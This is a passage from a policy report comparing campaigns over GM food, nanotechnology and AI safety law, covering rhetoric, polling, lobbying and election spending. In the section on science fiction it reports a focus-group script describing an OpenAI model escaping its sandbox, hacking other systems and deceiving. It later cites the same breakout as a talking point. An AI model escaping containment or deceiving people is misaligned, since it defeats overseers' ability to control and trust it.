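| They help a foreign rival | No clear example | No clear example | "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (OpenAI, March 2025) |

### Against science

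This charge is fair when critics reject the kind of evidence they would accept on another subject. An activist who still called GM food poisonous in 2016 was ignoring a large body of research. Bush's criticism of European governments also had some merit, as the World Trade Organization's later ruling against bans in six countries showed.

But many objections to a technology are not about scientific facts. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, recalls a case that the political scientist Langdon Winner made famous. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that let large farms pick their crop with far fewer workers. An estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared, and an organization representing farm workers sued university officials for spending public money on a machine that helped a few private interests. Many people dismissed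 the machine's opponents as "antitechnology". The workers were objecting to who gained from the machine, and evidence that it picked tomatoes well did not address that objection. Objections to patented seeds and unlabelled food were similar.

The ETC Group's best answer to the charge that it was an enemy of science came from toxicologists, who published early results on inhaled nanoparticles. The Royal Society could then share ETC's concern about loose particles while rejecting its call for a moratorium. AI safety advocates can answer the charge more easily because some leading AI researchers agree with them. It is hard to call those researchers enemies of science, even if they are wrong.

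### Science fiction and the word "doomer"

A danger can be real even if it has appeared in a film. Comparing a warning to science fiction is fair when critics cannot explain, step by step, how the harm would happen. Richard Smalley's chemical objections to Eric Drexler's assemblers properly challenged the steps in his argument, but Modzelewski's phrase "sci-fi notions" was only an insult. Critics also invite the comparison when they borrow from fiction, as with "Frankenfood".

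"Doomer" has a similar weakness. It suits somebody who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, but people apply it much more widely. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. Someone who accepts that figure expects humanity to survive and may still want safety rules, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Calling that person a doomer treats a disagreement about probabilities as a matter of temperament.

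People who use the word "doomer" may also have an argument. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," wrote Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, in August 2025. He pointed out that the leading models were performing about equally well, although some forecasters had expected one company's model to improve itself and leave the others behind. This was a reasonable point against that scenario, and it didn't depend on the label.

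Describing a real incident may be the best way to answer the charge that warnings about AI are science fiction. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on tests in July and August 2026, in which the research firm Engagious asked groups of conservative and liberal men and women to rate messages about AI as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and convinced the liberals fairly well but not the conservatives. The second described an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

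Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". The new script also included an admission that AI risk sounded like Hollywood, and participants themselves brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But the firm also changed other parts of the script and had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the incident.

### Who gains from the rules

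It is fair to ask about money when the audience has to take a speaker's word for something, or when the speaker would profit from a proposed rule. Organic food companies stood to gain from GM labels, and seed companies stood to lose. Asking about money becomes an evasion when it replaces examining the claim. "Mary Murphy" directed readers to Chapela's links with a campaign group, but the problem with his paper was a laboratory method that copied the wrong DNA.

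David Sacks made the best-known version of the charge in AI. In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

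Regulatory capture is when an industry gets the government to make or enforce rules that benefit the industry instead of the public. For example, a large company might ask for rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Sacks was in effect accusing Anthropic of frightening legislators into passing such rules.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, defended Anthropic. A week after the post, Anthropic's chief executive answered at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500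 million in yearly revenue, that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company would have preferred a federal standard but could not wait for Congress.

Some of the evidence supports Sacks. SB 53 resembled what Anthropic had requested a year earlier, and Amodei wrote that the company had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. Anthropic already had a safety policy, so following the law would cost it little. Fixed costs also take up the largest share of revenue at the smallest companies a law covers. If the paperwork cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just over the threshold but less than 0.1% for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was then $7 billion. The point about customers is also weaker than it sounds, because a start-up that builds products on Anthropic's models is not trying to compete with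 them.

But SB 53's main duties applied to Anthropic and a few rivals that could easily afford them, such as Google and Meta, not to the start-ups Sacks said he was protecting. Anthropic was also not the main cause of state legislation. Many of the AI bills states considered in 2025 dealt with subjects such as chatbots and hiring, and the company had given only cautious support even to the amended SB 1047.

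"Fear-mongering" also implies that the company was exaggerating. But within eight months of Sacks's post, after the news about Mythos, the administration was taking at least the danger of cyberattacks seriously, though this does not confirm Clark's larger fears.

Anthropic had asked for rules that suited it, as companies usually do. There is little evidence that those rules hurt start-ups or that its executives were pretending to be afraid. Sacks also had interests at stake, as a venture capitalist who had supported the moratorium on state AI laws. The exemption was Amodei's best answer because anyone could check it in the law. He also listed Anthropic's government contracts and its areas of agreement with Trump, which may have helped politically but didn't show whether the rules were fair. In December he was in Washington trying to repair relations with the White House, according to *Anthropic's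 Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025).

### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Critics of GM food faced their most serious moral accusation over Golden Rice. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues reported that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind each year from a lack of vitamin A, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

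Greenpeace calculated in 2001 that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked Golden Rice a day to get enough vitamin A. This was a fair criticism of the first version, which contained little beta-carotene. The criticism became much weaker in 2005, when researchers at the seed company Syngenta reported a version with up to 23 times as much.

In June 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to end its campaign against golden rice, asking how many poor people had to die before the world considered it a "crime against humanity". Greenpeace answered that nobody was blocking the rice and that it was still not ready after 20 years of research. Each side was partly right. Activists had torn up a field trial in the Philippines in 2013, and the controversy made regulators more cautious, but breeders had also struggled to match the yields of local varieties.

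The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over the previous decade. They assumed the rice was available from the early 2000s, before the improved version existed, so their figure probably overstates the harm opponents caused. But Greenpeace's answer also became untrue later. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, and an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024 in a case that Greenpeace and a Filipino farmers' network had helped to bring.

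Critics replied more convincingly that vitamin capsules and fortified food already worked. But both need continued funding and delivery, and a family could use them and eat Golden Rice too. The accusation was therefore fairest when opponents were keeping a finished product from people who wanted it, and weakest when breeders were still developing it.

The same distinction applies to medical AI. A rule that kept a proven diagnostic program out of hospitals would have identifiable victims. It is much harder to say who would die because a developer had to publish a safety plan for a general-purpose model. Safety advocates can answer Andreessen's "form of murder" charge by naming the products a rule would affect and estimating how long it would delay them. They also have to accept that a long moratorium on advanced AI could delay real treatments.

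### The race with China

The closest equivalent in the GM food debate to the charge of helping a rival involved Russia. Researchers at Iowa State University reported in 2018 that two Russian state outlets, RT and Sputnik, had published more articles mentioning GM organisms than five American news organizations combined. Russia apparently found the criticism useful, but that does not mean the American critics were working for it.

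AI companies came to use the race with China as a standard argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 warning that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry", and a remark OpenAI made a month later about the Chinese Communist Party. Leach studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, where most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. In her account, speakers portrayed alternatives to their preferred form of regulation as "everything from infeasible to anti-American".

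The argument is fair if a rule would slow American companies a lot and leave Chinese ones free to overtake them. Abiri replies that no lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safety, because the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a small delay matters more when the lead is small, so that figure also supports the other side. His more convincing arguments are that some rules barely slow companies down and that a dangerous model can harm the country that built it.

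The companies that ask for rules also invoke China. Amodei argued that selling advanced chips to China threatened America's lead far more than a single state law that applied only to the largest companies. In December 2025 Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, submitted testimony titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* to a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra, 2025). The best reply to the argument is to compare the harm from a particular rule with the harm from other policies, though this also strengthens the assumption that AI is a race.

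American voters seem less worried about losing the race than officials are. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that in April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even when the question presented them as a possible threat to America's lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, noted that a March poll also found AI guardrails more popular than leading China in technology, but that a coalition of creative organizations seeking copyright protection had paid for the poll. In the focus groups, Engagious found that some conservative men feared nothing would restrain China if America restrained itself, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

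### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Critics of AI also criticize one another. Many researchers who study bias, surveillance or labour conditions think that talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

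Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make this argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, calling companies' warnings "sophisticated marketing hype" because saying a product could destroy civilization implies that it is very powerful. They add that describing AI as an independent force hides the people and companies responsible for particular systems. Companies can profit from making their products seem powerful, but that does not explain why academics with nothing to sell give the same warnings, or why companies that supposedly wanted the publicity fought SB 1047.

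The philosopher Huw Price answered the editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price (2024) points out in *Big bang, low bar* that airlines have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he thinks a risk to the whole species should be at least that small before anyone ignores it. He concedes that the principle could justify stopping almost anything if people accepted every far-fetched warning, so it depends on the judgment of experts. He also sees no need to choose between the two kinds of harm, because the same regulators will have to deal with both.

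In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw people's concern away from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely or serious various outcomes were.

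The extinction stories made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The stories did not reliably reduce concern about present harm, which participants considered more likely whichever stories they had read.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the extinction stories lowered ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

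In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who worries about extinction, welcomed the finding but objected to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom". The study is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. But participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away. As the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments could not show how years of such coverage affect research funding, officials' time or the choice of experts. A grant-maker with a fixed budget has to choose between dangers. Legislators have less need to, and California, for example, enacted both SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots in autumn 2025.

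### Information can divide people

Promoters and critics often assume that the public would agree with them if it knew more. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested this assumption on nanotechnology. They described the experiment in a working paper, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008), and Nature Nanotechnology printed their article, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), in February 2009.

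Researchers surveyed 1,862 Americans in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology, while about 350 also read one paragraph on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks. Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks were greater, on a four-point scale where higher scores meant greater benefits. The researchers also measured people's values, distinguishing "individualists", who dislike interference with markets and personal choices, from "communitarians", who put more weight on the needs of the group.

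| Group | Average without the information | Average with it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |

The information left the overall average almost unchanged but moved the two groups in opposite directions. Communitarians had been slightly more favourable to nanotechnology than individualists, and with the information they became less favourable. The shifts were small on a four-point scale, and the researchers used a one-tailed test, which makes it easier to find a predicted effect. A similar split between people who accept social hierarchy and people who prefer equality was even weaker.

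The experiment also casts doubt on the idea, drawn from earlier polls, that familiarity with nanotechnology leads people to support it. Among people who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the extra information did not make unfamiliar people more favourable, as it should have if familiarity produced support. People who already liked new technology had probably been more likely to read about nanotechnology.

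A second experiment, in the summer of 2007, tested whether it mattered who made an argument. *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) describes how about 800 people read arguments for suspending or continuing nanotechnology development, attributed to invented university experts. Photographs and book titles, such as *The War on American Manhood*, suggested each expert's values. When the experts took the sides their values would suggest, readers divided more sharply by values. When experts of both kinds appeared on both sides, readers still disagreed, but their values barely predicted which side they took.

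AI may not divide people in the same way. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become strongly polarizing. Nanotechnology was not polarizing in 2006 either, but Kahan's participants divided over it after reading two paragraphs.

### Which AI messages persuade people

Several newer studies compared messages or policies about AI. In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes a federal override of state AI laws, published *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. Participants saw statements about AI without learning who had made them.

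| Author of the statement | Main idea | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Developers must cultivate "moral discernment" | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against "the working man" | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks | America should cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a "moral obligation" | 32% |

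Hardly anyone opposes moral discernment, and the Pope's statement did not ask for a law, so the gap between him and Andreessen does not show that criticism is twice as persuasive as praise. Comparing Altman with Andreessen is more useful because both praised AI. Only 18% disagreed with Altman's promise of scientific progress, while 31% disagreed with Andreessen.

In an experiment within the same survey, Toscano and Stone randomly told each participant that a Democratic or Republican candidate held one of three positions on AI, and asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates of both parties gained support if they favored making companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about overriding state laws, though those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly disliked the idea. The researchers acknowledge that people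 often misjudge what would change their vote. Few voters in the 2026 elections ranked AI among their main concerns.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries. Participants chose between invented sets of rules whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each feature. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. But they chose without hearing opponents' advertisements, and support for California's Proposition 37 also looked strong until the advertising began.

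### Lessons for AI safety arguments

The advice to choose varied messengers has the best experimental support, which comes from Kahan's second experiment. That experiment used invented experts and was about nanotechnology, so the effect could be weaker for well-known people arguing about AI. It still suggests that safety advocates should look for conservative governors and religious leaders as well as computer scientists, and should avoid appearing to belong to one party. They should not invent such people or hide who is paying them.

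Experiments also give advocates little reason to choose between present and future harms. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether combining the two makes an argument more persuasive, but the successful script in the Engagious focus groups combined them, moving from jobs, children and privacy to catastrophe.

The focus groups offer some weaker support for explaining mechanisms and giving evidence, because a real incident worked better than executives' warnings. Case studies also support this approach. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 disputes over particular AI systems and found that the outcome depended partly on whether challengers could point to a tangible harm and show who had caused it. They recommend documenting harms early. But they chose well-documented cases, so they may have missed challenges that failed without attracting attention.

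The focus groups and the cases also support asking for specific rules. Conservatives in the groups distrusted "more regulation" but grudgingly accepted particular measures, such as incident reports and government testing of AI systems. Specific proposals are easier to defend, too. Amodei could answer Sacks by pointing to a revenue threshold, while Pat Mooney had to keep explaining what his moratorium would cover.

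The only evidence for separating claims by how confident one is in them comes from these cases. David Quist and Ignacio Chapela made two claims about Mexican maize, and the weaker one gave their critics a reason to dismiss the whole paper, including the part that was probably right. An AI safety advocate could say that a model has already broken out of a test environment, that more capable models may be harder to contain, and that experts disagree about whether this could end in extinction. An opponent who disputes the last statement would still have to address the first.

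The case for disclosing funding also rests on the campaigns alone, and disclosure can do harm in the short term. Kevin Folta might have seemed less independent if he had disclosed his industry support at once, but his failure to do so later let opponents attack his largely correct statements about food safety. AI safety groups that take money from Anthropic or from wealthy donors face the same risk, and they can avoid it by naming the donor before somebody else does.

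## Whether the campaigns changed regulation

Nobody can observe what a law would have looked like without the campaign against it. Governor Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 even if no investor had objected. Comparing many campaigns can also mislead, because campaigners choose where to spend. A company that expects to lose a vote may spend heavily on it, so heavy spending can coincide with defeat even if the advertisements helped a little. Donors who want good relations with officeholders instead give to likely winners. AI companies and executives gave $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who held a safe seat in Louisiana, according to Citation Needed.

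For the same reason, win rates from the 2026 primaries are weak evidence of influence. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported by the summer, 25 had won their primaries, according to an article reprinted on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. All of Public First Action's candidates except Alex Bores had also won, although the two networks wanted different laws.

### Lobbying in Washington

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked Washington lobbyists to name the last issue they had worked on, so that the sample would not be limited to famous fights. The 98 issues in the sample ranged from trade with China to payments to social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

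After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of the 64 issues where the researchers could make the comparison. The side that gave more to election campaigns won 47% of the time, which is close to chance. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

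Money may matter more than those figures suggest, because well-funded groups usually faced well-funded opponents. One side had a large financial advantage on only 19 issues. Existing policy survived on six of the seven issues where its defenders were much richer, but changed on only five of the 12 where its challengers were. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised defenders' estimated chance of keeping a policy for two years from 76% to 94%, and challengers' estimated chance of winning some change from 17% to 32%. Both effects were weaker over four years.

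The White House made a much larger difference. Existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was.

Some proposals fail without any campaign against them. Telephone companies and nearly 100 other groups wanted to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills, and no organization opposed them. In 2000 the House passed a bill to abolish it with only two votes against, but the Senate ran out of time, and by the next session the budget surplus had disappeared. If someone had campaigned to keep the tax, the campaign would have looked successful.

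The study covered only federal policy, and it started from rules that earlier lobbying had influenced. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a few leading interest groups can affect policy even if the total spending on each side cancels out. Baumgartner and colleagues had looked for such an effect using Fortune magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbying organizations. A side with more of these organizations was no more likely to win, partly because they often opposed one another.

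### Elections and ballot measures

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined the results of 49 field experiments, including nine that Kalla and Broockman ran themselves. In a typical experiment, a real campaign contacted some voters and left a randomly chosen group alone, and researchers compared the two groups' choices. On average, contact had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact many months before the vote often persuaded people, but the effect faded before election day.

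Campaigns did persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where voters could not rely on a party label. Leading the Future's money therefore had a better chance of changing votes in Bores's primary than in the general election. But most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and home visits, and Kalla and Broockman had less evidence about television and online advertising. The experiments also cannot show whether the threat of spending frightens politicians.

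Older research on ballot measures had often found that spending made little difference, or that only the "No" side benefited from it. Stratmann (2006), in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?*, objected that those studies ignored how interest groups choose strategically where to campaign. Researchers in Oregon avoided that problem in 2008 with a field experiment that tested a political committee's mailings about ballot measures and involved around 18% of the state's households. They found that such campaigns could increase either approval or rejection of a measure, and did so by changing how people voted rather than who turned out.

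Advertising may have decided the two votes on GM labels. Californians supported Proposition 37 by three to one on 1 October 2012, but were evenly split by 11 October, after opponents had spent millions of dollars, according to High Country News' *The future of campaign spending*. The California and Washington measures would each have passed if 3% of "No" voters had switched sides.

Opponents of ballot measures also tend to do well. The broadcaster KQED reported that almost half of the big-spending "Yes" campaigns in California since 2010 had failed, compared with about one in five "No" campaigns. Money alone cannot explain the gap, since both groups spent heavily. Voters who are unsure about a new law can vote "No" to keep things as they are.

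### Regulatory capture and AI

David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through rules that would burden smaller companies. Researchers use the term more broadly. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) defines it as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By this definition, a law that suits a company is not capture if it also serves the public, or if legislators would have passed it anyway.

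In January and February 2024, Wei conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Experts in 15 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering policymakers towards some problems and away from others. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academics in ten. Most of the experts feared that the industry would get weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that kept out competitors.

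Most of the experts also thought that AI policy in the United States had not yet been captured. Capture would have been hard to prove, because they named 14 different goals for regulation and so did not agree on what the public interest required. The interviews took place before most of the AI campaigns began, and they recorded the experts' impressions of influence rather than its effects.

Counting the industry's arguments has the same limitation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes an analysis of 100 news stories that found 249 cases fitting patterns of capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The count shows that the industry's arguments reached the press, but officials may have ignored them.

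*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined one formal channel of influence, using 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies. This does not fit one theory of capture, which predicts that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material.

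Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to their associations. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, partly because many of the proposals had not led to a final rule. They cited research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. They excluded mass-produced comments because earlier research had found that these had little measurable influence on final rules. That earlier research is a reason to doubt that a long list of "grassroots" supporters helps much in persuading federal agencies.

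### The eight campaigns compared

In the last column of the table, "high" means the evidence directly connects a request to a change in the rules. "Moderate" means the campaign is a likely cause but others are plausible, and "low" means other causes explain the result at least as well.

| Campaign | What critics wanted | What the industry wanted | Recorded money | Resulting rule | Confidence that the campaign mattered |
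|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of GM food | Bans or strict limits | Approvals and willing buyers | About £1 million on British advertisements in 1998; $28 million by an American industry council, 2014–19 | EU halted new approvals until 2004; US kept approving crops | Low |
| Recruited scientists | Limits on GM crops and glyphosate | Credible defenders | $25,000 for Kevin Folta's outreach; no overall total | Mexico banned planting GM maize; US regulators dropped a plan for tighter seed rules | Low |
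| GM labels | Plain labels | No required labels, then a single federal rule | $45.6 million in California; $22 million in Washington | A weaker federal label that overrides state laws | Moderate for the state votes and the federal law |
| Nanotechnology | A study of molecular manufacturing (Drexler); a moratorium on new nanomaterials (ETC) | Research money without either | No total | A narrower study and no moratorium | Moderate for the study, low for the moratorium |
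| SB 1047 | Tests, audits and a ban on unsafe releases | A veto or lighter duties | No figure for this bill | A veto, then SB 53 | High for the amendments, moderate for the veto |
| Override of state AI laws | State laws kept, at least until Congress acted | One national rule | No figure for this issue | No federal override by early December 2026; a weaker law in New York | Low in Congress, moderate in New York |
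| 2026 elections | Legislators who favoured stronger rules | Allies in Congress | $37.6 million by Leading the Future | None yet | Low |
| Paid supporters, influencers and subpoenas | Safety laws and limits on OpenAI's restructuring | Visible public support; information about critics | $500,000–$600,000 on advertisements to recruit supporters | SB 53 passed; officials conditionally approved the restructuring | Low |

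The sums in the table are not comparable. A company can spend very little on changing a clause in a bill, and nobody has to report that cost separately, while the total spent on a television campaign is public. The table therefore can't show which campaigns got the most for their money.

### Blocking and passing

Most of the rows fit the idea that it is easier to block a new rule than to pass one. Opponents of SB 1047 lost in both houses of the legislature but needed to persuade only the governor to veto it. Biologists had a similar advantage in 1977 and 1978, when they could keep their freedom as long as Congress failed to agree on a bill. The industry had the harder task in 2025, when it wanted Congress to override state AI laws. It failed even though Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House supported the override.

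Blocking new rules or approvals helps whichever side benefits if nothing changes. American developers can usually release an AI model unless a law forbids it, so delay helps them. A new GM crop in the EU needs approval first, so governments that distrusted GM food could stop it by withholding their votes. Delay there helped the critics. In 2026, the industry got the law changed for many gene-edited plants, eight years after a court had ruled against it.

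Some rows in the table fit less well. Vermont passed its labelling law despite the companies' opposition, but the companies then persuaded Congress to override it. California and New York enacted AI safety laws, but only after their sponsors accepted weaker terms. Illinois is the clearest exception, because it required the audits that California dropped. Baumgartner and colleagues found that significant changes were about twice as common as modest ones, but many of the laws in the table were compromises.

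### Drafting and advertising

The nanotechnology and SB 1047 cases support the idea that working quietly on a law's wording achieves more than public advertising. The NanoBusiness Alliance asked Senate staff to remove a study of molecular manufacturing, and the final act left it out. Anthropic asked for specific changes to SB 1047, and Senator Wiener made many of them. In New York, Governor Hochul replaced much of the RAISE Act with California's wording after companies lobbied her.

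The Washington study also gives this explanation some support. When the researchers added up each side's resources, allies in government were the only resource with a statistically significant link to success. The link was most consistent for allies who can change a bill's text, such as committee leaders and senior agency officials, but even that link was weak.

Labeling is the main exception. Advertising probably changed enough votes in California and Washington to keep labels off packages altogether, which was a larger victory than any change in wording could have been. Private drafting can also fail. Harvard got its preferred preemption clause into a House bill in 1978, but the bill never became law. Anthropic had to promise to rewrite part of its federal AI bill after somebody leaked it.

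Historians may give drafting too much credit, because comparing two versions of a bill is much easier than tracing a change in public opinion, and because companies rarely disclose the private requests that legislators refused. The cases suggest that drafting matters most once some kind of law is likely, and that advertising matters most when voters decide the question themselves.

### Whether spending strengthens the opposition

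Monsanto's British advertisements are the best example of a campaign that may have backfired, although the press was already hostile to GM food. The two votes on labels suggest that campaigns can also work, since the companies spent far more than their opponents and won both.

The AI elections are harder to interpret. Axios reported in June 2026 that industry-backed groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters. But many of the groups' advertisements did not mention AI, so voters could react against the industry's money only if a candidate or reporter told them about it. Voters were already worried about energy costs and jobs when Leading the Future was starting, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). The spending may have increased their distrust but did not create it. It also cannot explain the Senate's 99–1 vote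 against the moratorium on state AI laws, because that vote took place before Leading the Future existed.

Research on nuclear power suggests that critics may respond more to victories than to spending. In *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*, Piazza and Perretti (2019) studied local protest after electricity companies decided whether to finish nuclear plants. Anti-nuclear protest increased after companies cancelled a plant, even though the immediate threat had gone. After they completed one, anti-nuclear protest decreased but protest about other causes increased. The sample covered 2,025 American counties between 1960 and 1995, according to SDA Bocconi's *Corporate decisions and local activism*.

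The companies did not cancel plants at random, so a growing local movement could partly explain both the cancellations and the later protests. The study also did not measure publicity spending. Still, it offers another explanation for the spread of the campaign against GM food in Europe, where each supermarket that gave in showed activists that they could win. The defeat of SB 1047 fits this explanation less well, because the bill's supporters did not move on to other causes. Most of its sponsors supported SB 53 the next year.

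### Food scares, party politics and more capable AI

Other events explain some of the results at least as well as the campaigns do. Mad cow disease had damaged British trust in food regulators before GM soybeans arrived, while no major safety scare turned the public against nanotechnology.

Party politics matters most in the federal disputes over AI. The 2025 moratorium failed partly because Republicans objected to their own party's proposal. In November 2026, Democrats won seats in many places where AI was a minor issue. Axios had written in July that AI alone was not clearly deciding which candidates won.

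Data centers gave voters a separate reason to oppose AI companies. The Texas Tribune reported that data centers using large amounts of power and water were spreading across Texas as AI money entered the state's primaries. Results like the Senate race in South Carolina therefore do not show how much voters were opposing the candidate's donors and how much they were opposing data centers.

The rapid advance of AI probably did more than any campaign to change the debate in Washington in 2026. Lori Trahan said that news about Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted her to work on a federal bill, and the Trump administration began voluntary reviews of new models soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. But Mythos could not have prompted the first state laws, because Newsom signed SB 53 a little over six months before the announcement and Hochul signed the RAISE Act more than three months before it.
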